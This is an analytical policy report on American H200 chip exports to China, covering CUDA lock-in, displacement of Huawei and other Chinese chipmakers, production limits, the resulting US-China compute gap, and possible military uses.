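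Dependence would also require sales to continue for years, because a company reconsiders its supplier whenever it replaces its chips. Nvidia would have to be available at two successive replacements for a company's reliance on it to last beyond the first generation of chips. If chips last four years, that requires at least four years of dependable supply, but Washington has stopped sales three times since 2022.

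Small imports might still keep Chinese developers partly dependent on American technology for training, where CANN is weakest and Beijing has been most willing to admit H200s. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips that they already own, rent abroad or obtain illegally, which keeps CUDA in use without licensed sales.

But rationing weakens lock-in even where Nvidia's chips remain popular. A company that can import only some of the chips it needs has to use Chinese chips for the rest of its work, so its engineers must write and maintain code for both. DeepSeek already publishes such code. Even if a company with this code keeps buying every Nvidia chip that Beijing allows, it has already done much of the work that was supposed to deter it from switching.

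## Whether imported chips displace Chinese ones

Even if Chinese developers never come to depend on Nvidia, American sales might still hurt Huawei and its domestic rivals. This displacement can take three forms. A Chinese maker can lose an order. It can earn less, or expect to, and so spend less on factories and new designs. It can also lose experience, because when the most demanding customers use Nvidia's chips, they report problems to Nvidia's engineers instead of Huawei's. The last two can happen even to a maker that sells every chip it can build.

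### Lost sales and the size of the shortage

If China imports $M$ chips and a share $d$ of them replaces domestic chips, China's supply grows by

$$M(1-d).$$

One million imported chips add a full million to China's supply at $d=0$. At $d=0.3$ they add 700,000, and Chinese makers lose 300,000 sales.

The value of $d$ depends on whether Chinese makers are short of customers or short of production capacity. Suppose they can build two million chips a year and Chinese companies want three million at the going price. A million imported chips would then go to companies that would otherwise have gone without, and Chinese factories would still sell everything they make. If companies wanted only 2.7 million, the first 700,000 imports would fill the gap and the last 300,000 would take orders from Chinese makers. With $E$ for the number of unfilled orders,

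$$d=\frac{\max(0,\;M-E)}{M}.$$

So $d$ also depends on how many chips China imports. It is zero until imports fill the shortage, and every chip after that replaces a Chinese one. The formula treats all chips as equal, but an H200 is about a third faster than Huawei's Ascend 910C on 8-bit numbers, so a million H200s would fill a shortage of about 1.3 million 910Cs.

Reserving buyers for domestic makers, like a shortage, keeps imports from displacing Chinese chips. A state-funded data centre that is allowed to install only Chinese chips will not cancel its Huawei order when H200s become available.

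### Signs that Chinese chips sell out

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, told journalists in September 2026 that the company could not make enough AI chips for China alone and therefore had no plans for a full expansion abroad. Asked how Huawei would persuade developers to train models on Ascend, he said the limit would be how many chips it could supply, according to a summary published by Huawei (2026). Xu has an interest in describing Huawei's chips as sold out, but rising prices support his claim. Huawei's 950PR card rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 in September, and the older 910C board from about 90,000 to more than 110,000, according to Reuters reporting in The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller maker, diverted processors to ByteDance that it had set aside for its own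 use.

Rising memory costs explain part of these increases. But a maker that was short of customers would have had trouble passing the costs on.

Shipment figures from the market research firm IDC give a rough idea of what happens when imports fall. Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that IDC counted 2.008 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them, about 530,000 (44%) fewer than a year earlier. IDC's growth rates imply a total of about 1.9 million in the first half of 2025, so all other suppliers together increased their shipments by about 640,000.

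The figures are as compatible with $d=0$ as with the view that Chinese chips replaced Nvidia's one for one and that renewed imports would reverse this. If Chinese makers sold everything they could build in both years, they would have shipped the same number in 2026 with Nvidia still in the market, and the total would have been about 2.5 million. The price rises and diverted chips suggest that they did.

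The accounts of Cambricon, one of Huawei's main domestic rivals, are harder to interpret. Its revenue doubled to 3.53 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, but its inventory had grown by 41% since June to 11.7 billion yuan, more than nine months of sales at that rate. In *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (2026), 郑 interprets the balance sheet as a sign of heavy purchasing. A chipmaker that fears a memory shortage would stock up on components, and Cambricon has promised at least 100 billion yuan of revenue over 2026 to 2028. That would require an average of about 10 billion a quarter from October 2026, nearly three times its third-quarter revenue. But unsold chips would also count as inventory, and the total does not separate them from memory and unfinished wafers.

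### How many chips Chinese makers produce

Estimates of Chinese AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four, partly because some count dies and others count finished chips. A die is a single piece of silicon, and Huawei's 910C combines two, so 1.6 million dies make at most 800,000 of these chips. Each finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, collects several estimates, including one by SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but had enough HBM for only 200,000 to 300,000 chips.

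Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026 and to have up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in all, including those already in stock, according to MEXC's *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*. Huawei also aimed to make about 750,000 of its newer 950PR chips, with full-scale shipments in the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

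| Who made the estimate | Period | Chips | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | 200,000 | All Chinese makers |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | 300,000 to 400,000 | Huawei |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 200,000 to 300,000 | Huawei |
| Hiscott | 2025 | 805,000 | Huawei |
| Bloomberg's sources | 2026 | 600,000 | Huawei's 910C only |
| Tom's Hardware | 2026 | 750,000 | Target for Huawei's 950PR only |
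| McGuire | 2026 | 1 million, or 2 million in a deliberately high case | Huawei |
| IDC | January to June 2026 | 572,000 | Huawei's shipments |

IDC also says that Huawei shipped more than 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025, more than the Commerce Department expected from all of China in the whole year. The department may have been wrong. But McGuire notes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and chips built from that stock would count as Huawei's shipments without being fully Chinese-made. This matters for 2027 and later because the stock will run out.

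Four other Chinese makers had a combined 19% of the market in the first half of 2026, according to IDC: Alibaba's T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Together with Huawei, which had 28%, they accounted for 47% of the market, or about 940,000 chips.

### Why output cannot rise quickly

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) seems to be the tightest limit on Chinese chip production. Since Washington restricted HBM exports in December 2024, Chinese makers have increasingly bought it on the grey market, typically at several times the price paid elsewhere, according to The Standard. Huawei says its 950 series uses HBM it designed itself, but has not said who manufactures it.

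The processors are also hard to make. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, builds the 950PR without the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses, and Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer working dies from each wafer. Joining two dies in one package, as Huawei does in the 910C, adds another step that can fail. Huawei also needs the same production lines for its phones. Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, has admitted that China lacks enough advanced capacity for both phones and AI chips, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026).

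SMIC aims to raise its most advanced production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. If it succeeds and the supply of memory chips keeps up, the shortage could shrink quickly. Until then, extra demand mostly raises prices.

Even so, $d$ is probably a little above zero, because output is not completely fixed. If imports pushed down the price of AI chips, Chinese makers would buy less grey-market memory at several times the normal price, and Huawei might use more of its wafers for phones. Suppose that for each yuan by which the price falls, Chinese makers build $x$ fewer chips and buyers want $y$ more. The price then has to fall until the two changes together absorb the imports, so

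$$d=\frac{x}{x+y}.$$

As an invented example, if a 10,000-yuan fall in price would cut Chinese output by 20,000 chips ($x$) and raise purchases by 180,000 ($y$), importing 200,000 chips would displace 20,000 Chinese ones, and $d$ would be 0.1. Nobody has published estimates of the real numbers. Because memory and wafers limit Chinese production, $x$ should be small compared with $y$.

Large imports of H200s could displace Huawei's 950DT, its best card for training. Huawei has quoted more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for the 950DT, while Chinese companies ordered H200s in December 2025 at about $27,000. The 950DT also appears to be slower. McGuire calculates from Huawei's own plans that it has less processing performance than the 910C, which is slower than the H200. If Beijing let companies import as many H200s as they liked at that price, many would have little commercial reason to buy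 a 950DT, and Huawei would have to cut its price or lose orders.

Beijing has not allowed anything close to this. The 30,000 to 60,000 H200s that had probably reached the mainland by November 2026 match the computing power of at most about 80,000 910Cs. Even if they had displaced that many Huawei sales, the loss would have been only about 7% of a year's shipments at the rate of early 2026. Beijing limits the damage by restricting $M$, whatever the true value of $d$.

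### The forecast of December 2025

Just before Trump announced H200 sales, the Institute for Progress forecast that China's output of AI chips would be 1–2% of American production in 2026, down from 1–4% in 2025. It relied on this forecast to argue that imports would add to China's supply rather than replace domestic chips. Full-year figures are not yet available, but first-half figures allow a rough check.

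Doubling Huawei's first-half shipments gives about 1.14 million chips for 2026. McGuire calculated that two million Huawei chips would have about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output that year, so 1.14 million would have about 2.3%. If the other four Chinese makers' chips were as powerful as Huawei's, they would bring the total to just under 4%.

Several adjustments would lower this figure. The Institute for Progress compared China with total American production, including processors designed by Google and AMD. Some of Huawei's dies may have come from TSMC. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would make 50% more chips in 2026 than in 2025, but its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July more than doubled from a year earlier. Higher prices may account for some of that increase. On the other hand, Huawei's second half may be much better than its first because of the 950PR.

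The forecast therefore looks roughly right, or too low by perhaps a factor of two. An error of that size would not change the argument about displacement, because the shortage in China depends on how Chinese output compares with Chinese demand, and Huawei still could not meet that demand.

The Institute for Progress's expectations about timing and politics have held up less well. It noted that Huawei did not plan to match the H200 until the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest. Huawei now expects its 960DT in the first quarter of that year, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to Reuters reporting in Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. The institute also expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in significant volumes because Beijing had not restricted the chip, but Chinese customs began turning it away the following month.

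### Lost investment

Imports may lead a Chinese chipmaker to invest less even if it has orders for every chip it can make. More chips on the market mean lower prices and smaller profits, and investors may hesitate to fund a factory if they expect Nvidia to take its customers. This effect on investment is a better argument for H200 sales than lost orders, because Chinese supply would be lower for many years if factories weren't built.

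Investors seem to regard Nvidia's troubles as good news for Chinese chipmakers. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* reports that shares in several of them rose after the controversy over Nvidia's chief executive in the autumn of 2026, but it also reports strong results that could explain the rise.

Investors still bought shares in Chinese chip designers despite the prospect of H200 sales. Moore Threads, founded by a former Nvidia executive, went public in Shanghai in early December 2025, a few days before Trump's announcement, and raised about 8 billion yuan ($1.1 billion). MetaX, another designer, raised about 4.2 billion yuan before its shares began trading on 17 December, more than a week after the announcement. They closed that day at nearly eight times the offer price, although first-day prices partly reflect excitement about new listings.

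A new chip factory takes years to build and should run for a decade or more. Imports would deter investors from building one only if they seemed likely to continue for much of that time. Washington has cut off supply three times since 2022, and the H200 was already an old design when it went on sale to China. Beijing can also reassure investors by promising to keep imports low, or pay for the factories itself. Xu described complete self-sufficiency in chips as the only path forward for the government, the industry and Huawei.

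A few hundred thousand H200s would therefore be unlikely to stop a Chinese factory. A credible promise of unlimited American chips for ten years might, but Washington has never considered one, and Beijing could refuse to let the chips in.

### Lost experience

Chinese chipmakers could lose experience even while they sell everything they produce. A company with both H200s and Huawei's Ascends will probably train its largest model on the H200s and use the Ascends to answer routine requests. Huawei then does not learn how its chips perform when thousands of them train a model for weeks. Beijing's reported instruction to use H200s for training encourages this division of work.

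HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, says software had been the main barrier to Ascend's adoption but had become less of one over the previous 18 months, as ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports from an article in The Register. During those months, customers were moving work to Ascend because they could not get enough Nvidia chips, and some improved the software themselves. DeepSeek's new Ascend libraries let developers write for Nvidia and Huawei chips through the same Python interface, which Huxiu expects will make switching easier for other customers.

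More H200s in 2024 and 2025 might have delayed this progress. By September 2026 it was probably too late to prevent it, since Huawei had installed more than 1,000 systems built around the 910C. If each has 384 chips, the number McGuire gives for Huawei's CloudMatrix system, together they contain at least 384,000. The systems' owners are already finding faults in every use except perhaps the largest training runs.

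H200s could still slow the adoption of Huawei's chips for training. Xu expects many Chinese developers to start training on the 950DT in 2027, and a laboratory with 10,000 H200s has less reason to be among the first. But no laboratory has enough H200s to do without Chinese chips for long, and officials can persuade one to try Huawei's Ascend chips anyway, as they reportedly did with DeepSeek. H200s are likely to delay some developers' adoption by months.

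### What happened to Nvidia's market share

Nvidia's best evidence that export controls help its Chinese competitors is its own loss of customers. Jensen Huang said in October 2025, "We went from 95% market share to 0%," in an interview quoted by TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*. He said he couldn't imagine any policymaker thinking that was a good idea. In August 2026 Nvidia warned investors that its exclusion from China's data centres was helping competitors gain more customers and developers.

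Huang's "zero" is hard to reconcile with IDC's figures, which give Nvidia 34% of the chips shipped in the first half of 2026, still ahead of Huawei. Nvidia's share was 55% in 2025, according to Dünya's *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor*. IDC did not say which products it counted, or whether it included smuggled ones. Huang was probably talking about Nvidia's own sales of data-centre processors, so he and IDC could both be right if most of IDC's 678,000 chips were workstation cards, resellers' existing stock, or smuggled goods. In that case, "zero" describes Nvidia's official data-centre business well but exaggerates how far Chinese companies have stopped using its products.

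Xu said in September that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China. Huawei gave no data, but the claim may have become true after June. Chip counts also hide large differences in quality. For example, a smuggled B300 is three times as fast as a 910C on 8-bit numbers.

### Did American controls create the competition?

Supporters of sales can use these events to argue persuasively that losing the H20 brought Chinese chipmakers customers and money they might never have had if Nvidia had stayed. In 2024, when Chinese companies could buy the H20, Nvidia sold roughly a million of them in China. Huawei's chips were hard to use, and most companies had little reason to put up with them. After the H20 became unavailable, Huawei's AI chip revenue went from $7.5 billion in 2025 to an expected $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. In the third quarter of 2026, Moore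 Threads' revenue was almost 19 times what it had been a year earlier, and MetaX's was more than four times as high.

Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that the restrictions "appear to have spurred" Chinese substitution. In the paper's own data, which cover software, Chinese developers' copying of public code for language models rose by 0.143 copies per project per week around major American policy events, compared with 0.012 for American developers. This is some evidence that Chinese developers respond to restrictions, but copying code is much easier than making chips.

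For more than two years after Washington first restricted AI chip exports in October 2022, the controls lowered the quality of the chips Nvidia could sell in China but did not drive it out of the market. Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, grew from $5.8 billion in 2022 to $10.3 billion in 2023 and $17.1 billion in 2024, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?*. China's share of Nvidia's total revenue fell from 21.5% to 13%, but only because sales elsewhere grew faster.

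Both governments caused the 2025 collapse. Washington blocked the H20 for three months, and Beijing ordered tech firms not to buy Nvidia's chips. Huang was more willing to say so in September than a month later. After Beijing's order that September, he told CNBC that Nvidia could serve a market only with that country's consent, according to Quartz's *China is banning its tech firms from buying Nvidia's chips*.

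Beijing's orders were partly a reaction to Washington, since the April stop had given Chinese officials a reason to distrust American supply. According to Phenomenal World, Lutnick's remark about selling chips to get Chinese developers "addicted" also angered the officials so much that they quickly told companies not to buy the H20. If this is right, his remark did more to stop H20 sales than the export rules then in force.

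Much of China's effort to make its own chips is older than either government's restrictions on Nvidia. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and Jin and colleagues note that the five-year plans beginning in 2016 and 2021 both prioritized technological self-reliance. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, and Cambricon listed its shares in 2020. Earlier American pressure may have influenced some of this, since Washington had restricted trade with Huawei from May 2019, but the 2022 controls cannot have caused it.

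So Beijing's plans probably explain why China had AI chipmakers, and Nvidia's absence explains much of how fast they found customers from 2025. The available figures don't let us separate the two effects more precisely. Hygon attributes its growth in 2026 to a shift from policy-driven to market-driven demand for Chinese chips, according to Global Times' *China’s semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months*. But the market is short of Nvidia chips partly because of policy.

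American controls have also held Chinese chipmakers back by restricting their access to memory, manufacturing equipment and TSMC. Huawei gained customers when Nvidia left, but it could not build chips for all of them. The claim that controls helped Huawei therefore applies mainly to the controls on finished chips, which Washington could relax while keeping the others.

Relaxing export controls would not simply reverse their effects. Huawei's customers have already adapted their software, its engineers have learned from those customers, and companies that remember the April 2025 restrictions will keep a second supplier. New imports would start to take many orders from Huawei only once Chinese production had nearly caught up with demand. Beijing would then need American chips less and have more reason to keep them out.

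## How much sales narrow the American lead in computing power

Most imported chips add to China's total instead of replacing domestic ones, so each H200 that China installs narrows the compute gap, the ratio of American to Chinese AI compute. The estimated size of that gap depends a good deal on what one counts.

### What goes into the ratio

The American lead over China is much wider in chip production than in installed computing power. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 26 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026. But according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, or about seven times as much to the United States. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives China 15% and the rest of the world outside the United States 10%, which implies that the United States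 has five times as much as China. China's stock includes years of legal Nvidia purchases and many smuggled chips, which are not part of Huawei's output.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The H100, the H200's predecessor, has slower memory but calculates just as fast, so one H200 counts as one H100-equivalent of processing power. Epoch AI notes that its estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Counting those would narrow the American lead further.

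The ratio also depends on the number format. Nvidia's best Blackwell chip, the B300, can calculate with numbers stored in 4 bits (FP4) as well as 8 (FP8), while the H200 needs at least 8. A B300 does 8-bit arithmetic as fast as 2.3 H200s. If its owner can use 4-bit arithmetic throughout, it matches 6.8 H200s. The ratio is 3.4 by total processing performance, the measure used in the American rules.

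A country's total computing power is also a poor guide to how much any one laboratory has. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. China as a whole had roughly two million at the end of 2025, if smuggled chips were a third of the total. One Chinese company with all of those chips could have rivalled OpenAI, but they are divided among many companies.

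### Can enough older chips match newer ones?

Supporters of H200 sales argue that the chip's age makes it safe to sell. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, points out that the H200's generation dates from 2022, so China would get good American chips but not the best ones. Kessler made a similar argument in January 2026, saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", Financial Express reports.

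A buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them, and Hopper chips were far from obsolete when Trump announced the sales. According to the Institute for Progress, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025. The institute also found that developers had trained frontier models on each recent chip generation for about four years on average, which would keep Hopper relevant through 2026. That argument weakens as Hopper ages, and Nvidia now releases new generations faster.

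The institute estimates that a training cluster of H200s costs about 50% more than an equally fast one of B300s. An eight-chip B300 server performs 36 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second and an H200 server 16 quadrillion, so a developer needs 2.25 H200 servers to match each B300 server. An H200 server rents for $22.58 an hour, which brings the total to about $51, against $41.24 for the B300 server. The H200 servers also use more electricity in total and need more than twice as many network connections.

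| Part of the cost | Share of a B300 cluster's cost | H200 cost relative to B300 | Contribution to the H200 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 1.23 | 0.87 |
| Network | 19% | 2.25 | 0.43 |
| Energy | 10% | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.45 |

That makes 45% extra, and an additional layer of switches for the larger network would bring it closer to 50%.

The calculation uses American rental prices to estimate what servers cost to buy, assumes that network equipment costs the same per chip in both clusters, and compares the chips on 8-bit arithmetic. The choice of 8-bit arithmetic matters most. No American developer was known to train entirely in 4-bit arithmetic at scale at the end of 2025. If they learned to, a B300 server would do the work of 6.75 H200 servers, and the same method would give a cost more than four times as high.

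Prices in China also look less favourable than American rents. Chinese companies ordered H200s at about $27,000, while Epoch AI puts a B300 at roughly $40,000. If server costs follow chip prices, matching a B300's computing power with H200s costs about two thirds more. AI Futures Project, using a different comparison, tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without American restrictions. At the unofficial mainland price of about $900,000 per H200 server, matching one B300 server would cost more than $2 million, while the eight B300 chips alone cost about $320,000. So the institute's 50% applies if Chinese companies can import freely. A company that Beijing keeps short of permits may have to pay several times as much.

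The H200 compares better on inference, where memory bandwidth is the usual bottleneck. It provides about 10% more bandwidth per dollar of rent than the B300. Nvidia advertises Blackwell as 30 times better than the H200 at inference. The institute divides that figure by 2 because Nvidia compared 4-bit with 8-bit arithmetic, by 3.5 for the H200's network handicap, and by 2.5 because H200s are cheaper, which leaves Blackwell about 1.7 times better per dollar.

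The network step is the most doubtful. Nvidia links 72 Blackwells into one fast group but sells H200s in groups of eight, and the institute thinks Chinese engineers might build larger groups. If they can't, it expects Blackwell to be 2.5 to 5 times as cost-effective as the H200 for large models that have to answer quickly. This exception is substantial because such models power many of the most popular AI services.

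### Forecasts of unrestricted and capped sales

The Institute for Progress estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the American advantage in computing power for 2026 would be 21 times with 8-bit arithmetic and 49 times with 4-bit. It also modelled unlimited H200 sales at different levels of Chinese demand. In the body of its report, the advantage falls to between 4.0 and 1.3 times, or to between 6.7 and 2.1 times if American companies use 4-bit arithmetic. The summary gives a single range of 6.7 to 1.2 times. The body labels the 4.0 to 1.3 range as 4-bit, but its reasoning only works if that range is 8-bit.

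The differences between these figures are small compared with the drop from 21 or more. The lowest figures assume very large Chinese purchases, some smuggling of Blackwells, and up to $15 billion in government subsidies. They also account for factories switching from making Blackwells for Americans to making H200s for China. Purchases that large looked realistic in December 2025, before Beijing began to keep the chips out.

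McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), calculates that buying three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute that year than it could make itself in any year until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally, each would get 750,000, with nearly three times the compute of xAI's Colossus data centre, then the world's largest.

On paper, the January 2026 rule prevented such volumes by capping exports to China at half the number of chips sold to American customers. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, about 85% of them (1.7 million) to American customers. The cap would therefore allow 850,000 H200s, plus AMD MI325X chips equivalent to about 40,000 more, for a total of about 890,000 H200-equivalents. *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*,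 from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates about one million because it counts all two million H200s as American sales.

These figures could change. CNAS expected the cap to stay about where it was because Americans had moved on to newer chips, while the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, expected it to rise by 150,000 a quarter before levelling off. Each product has its own cap, so CNAS calculates that China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if Washington licensed every chip the rule newly allows, including the H100. The same formula would permit far more computing power if Washington applied it to Blackwell chips. CFR estimates that it could then allow 2.5 million GB300s in 2027, enough to raise the compute China installs that year by more than 1,000%.

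It is harder to say how much the H200 cap adds to China's own supply, because estimates of Chinese production differ. CFR calculates that one million H200s would increase the compute China installs in 2026 by 250%, which implies domestic production equal to 400,000 H200s. CNAS assumes 390,000. The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts a million chips at about four times Chinese output, which implies about 250,000.

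By September, these production figures looked too low. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone will make the equivalent of 880,000 H200s in 2026. CNAS had relied partly on a forecast that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit Huawei, but Epoch AI thinks that half of Huawei's chips this year, the 950PRs, use a slower, more plentiful kind. On its estimate, a million H200s would slightly more than double China's new compute, which is still a very large increase but much smaller than 250%.

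### The gap at different volumes

The newer figures can be used to calculate how Beijing's rationing affected the gap. For America's new computing power in 2026, this calculation uses Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's output, 23 million H100-equivalents. That figure includes chips Nvidia sells to other countries but excludes the processors Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the errors partly offset each other. China's total is roughly 1.5 million, made up of Huawei's 880,000 and about 600,000 from the four smaller makers, assuming their chips are as powerful as Huawei's. The calculation also assumes that China's imports neither displace Chinese chips nor reduce the American supply.

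| H200s reaching the mainland in 2026 | What the number corresponds to | China's new compute (million H100-equivalents) | Compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No licensed sales | 1.50 | 15.3 |
| 45,000 | Middle of the estimate for deliveries by November | 1.55 | 14.9 |
| 100,000 | | 1.60 | 14.4 |
| 600,000 | The stock in Hong Kong | 2.10 | 11.0 |
| 1 million | Roughly the American cap | 2.50 | 9.2 |
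| 2 million | Chinese orders in December 2025 | 3.50 | 6.6 |

If Beijing had let companies buy what they wanted, the gap would have narrowed to about 9 with the American cap and 6.6 without it. Because Beijing rationed purchases, the gap stayed close to 15 and the cap had no effect. The American lead in new compute therefore survived the H200 policy almost intact, but Washington can't count on the rationing to continue, because Chinese officials could admit the chips held in Hong Kong whenever their owner is willing to deliver them.

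Other baselines change the size of the gap more than the pattern. If all of Nvidia's output were B300s and only 8-bit arithmetic counted, the American figure would be a third lower, and the gap would start at 10 and fall to 6 with a million H200s, the same 40% drop. If Huawei were China's only chipmaker, the gap would start at 26 and fall to 12.

The table may understate how much sales narrow the American lead if making H200s takes factory capacity from newer chips. An H200 contains one processor die and six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, while a Blackwell contains two dies and eight stacks. A million new H200s therefore use as many dies as 500,000 Blackwells and as many memory stacks as 750,000. In the worse case, where memory limits production, the United States loses 750,000 B300s, equivalent to about 2.6 million H100s, and the gap at a million H200s is about 8 rather than 9. CNAS doubts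 that exporters could honestly certify that American customers would lose nothing, since TSMC's chief executive had said that its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. But Nvidia already had around 700,000 H200s in stock when sales were announced, and selling those did not reduce future supply.

Chip sales can leave the American lead smaller than it would be without them, even as the lead grows from year to year. CNAS expects this if exports stay fixed and American compute keeps tripling annually. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Very roughly, 11 million were in the United States and two million in China, a ratio of 5.5. Adding 15 million American units for 2026, the 8-bit figure, and 1.5 million Chinese ones raises the ratio to 7.4. If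 China had also received a million H200s, the ratio would still have risen slightly, to 5.8, but two million would have lowered it to 4.7. Smuggling during 2026 would lower all three figures.

### From compute to better models

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14, according to Epoch AI. That lag is shorter than the compute gap alone would suggest. McGuire reports that the compute needed for a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a seven-month lag corresponds to only a 2.3-fold gap in compute. A developer with a fifth of its rival's compute would be about 13 months behind, and one with a fifteenth would be nearly two years behind.

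Several things could explain the difference. Chinese companies can put much of their compute into one training run and learn from methods that others have published. Some also have better chips than the official trade allows. The Indian Express describes a recent study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open models, suggesting that developers trained them on banned Blackwells. If so, China's best laboratories already use more advanced chips than the H200s under debate, though probably fewer than they would like.

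If the growth rate of 4.2 is taken at face value, H200 sales that narrowed the gap from 15 to 9 would be worth roughly four months of progress. The effect on the average lag may be smaller, since Chinese developers lag less than their compute predicts. It could be much larger for a single laboratory that received most of the chips. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that 280,000 H200s would have given DeepSeek as much computing power as xAI's Colossus 2 data centre had in March 2026. Individual companies received about 10,000 each, less than 4% of that number.

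Some observers think efficiency will make these comparisons less important. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, argues in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that limited access to chips has pushed Chinese developers towards models that need less compute, and that Chinese chips have begun to power training runs. The best-known example is Meituan's training run. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* asks whether Meituan's account of it is technically plausible.

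More efficient methods let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer chips. But American developers can usually adopt the same methods and use the compute they save on larger models, so efficiency gains do not by themselves bring the two sides closer. New methods help China most when Chinese developers keep them secret or when they work better on Chinese chips than on American ones.

Chinese developers say that chips still matter. McGuire notes that DeepSeek named access to compute as its main constraint in its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model, and eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) found Chinese technology leaders lowering expectations the following month. When Washington restricted rented compute abroad in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China". These companies want more chips and so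 have a reason to complain, but such statements also make their own prospects look worse to investors and customers.

### Serving users

Compute has a more direct effect on how many people a company can serve. IAPS calculates that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million monthly users with 100,000 H200s, or about 8,000 users per chip, based on the number of word fragments each chip can produce. At that rate, the 10,000 chips that ByteDance received would be enough for about 80 million users. These figures depend heavily on what people ask for, since an AI agent working on a task for an hour uses far more compute than a chatbot answering one question.

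Beijing told companies to use their H200s for training, but this can also increase their capacity for inference, because a company that moves its training to H200s can use its older Nvidia chips to serve users. Similarly, the January rule keeps H200s out of Chinese-owned data centres abroad, but CFR argues that with more American chips at home, Chinese companies could send more Chinese chips overseas. These effects are small with 45,000 H200s. If sales reached the cap, CNAS notes, China would gain nearly as much compute as OpenAI had deployed in late 2025.

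### Military use

Michael Horowitz, a technology scholar at CFR, argues that military considerations make the timing of sales matter more. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, he writes that competition for AI markets will last a long time, but that military competition could peak sooner. He notes that many American military leaders think Xi wants to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027. Chips that China received in 2026 could matter at that point even if the United States later built a much wider lead.

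There is good evidence that China's armed forces want commercial AI. IAPS cites dozens of military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models, and procurement records that mention command and control, surveillance, battlefield decisions and faked media for psychological operations. CNAS cites research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that nearly three quarters of the organisations that won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. The Pentagon also buys AI from civilian firms, through contracts worth $800 million with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

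Washington has few ways to enforce the January rule's ban on military use. CFR notes that the most likely buyers include Tencent, which the US Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. CNAS suggests that BIS require technology that reports a chip's location. Such technology could reveal that someone had moved a chip to a military site, but not that an officer was using it remotely. It would also add to Beijing's worry about back doors.

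The size of the national compute gap matters little for many of these military uses, because running a finished model takes few chips. The 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek's V4-Pro take up 1.6 terabytes at 8 bits each. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so two eight-chip servers can hold the model. A military that wanted a hundred copies would need 1,600 chips, well below the number that have already reached the mainland, and it could use Chinese chips instead. Neither the 50% cap nor Beijing's quotas could prevent a deployment of that size.

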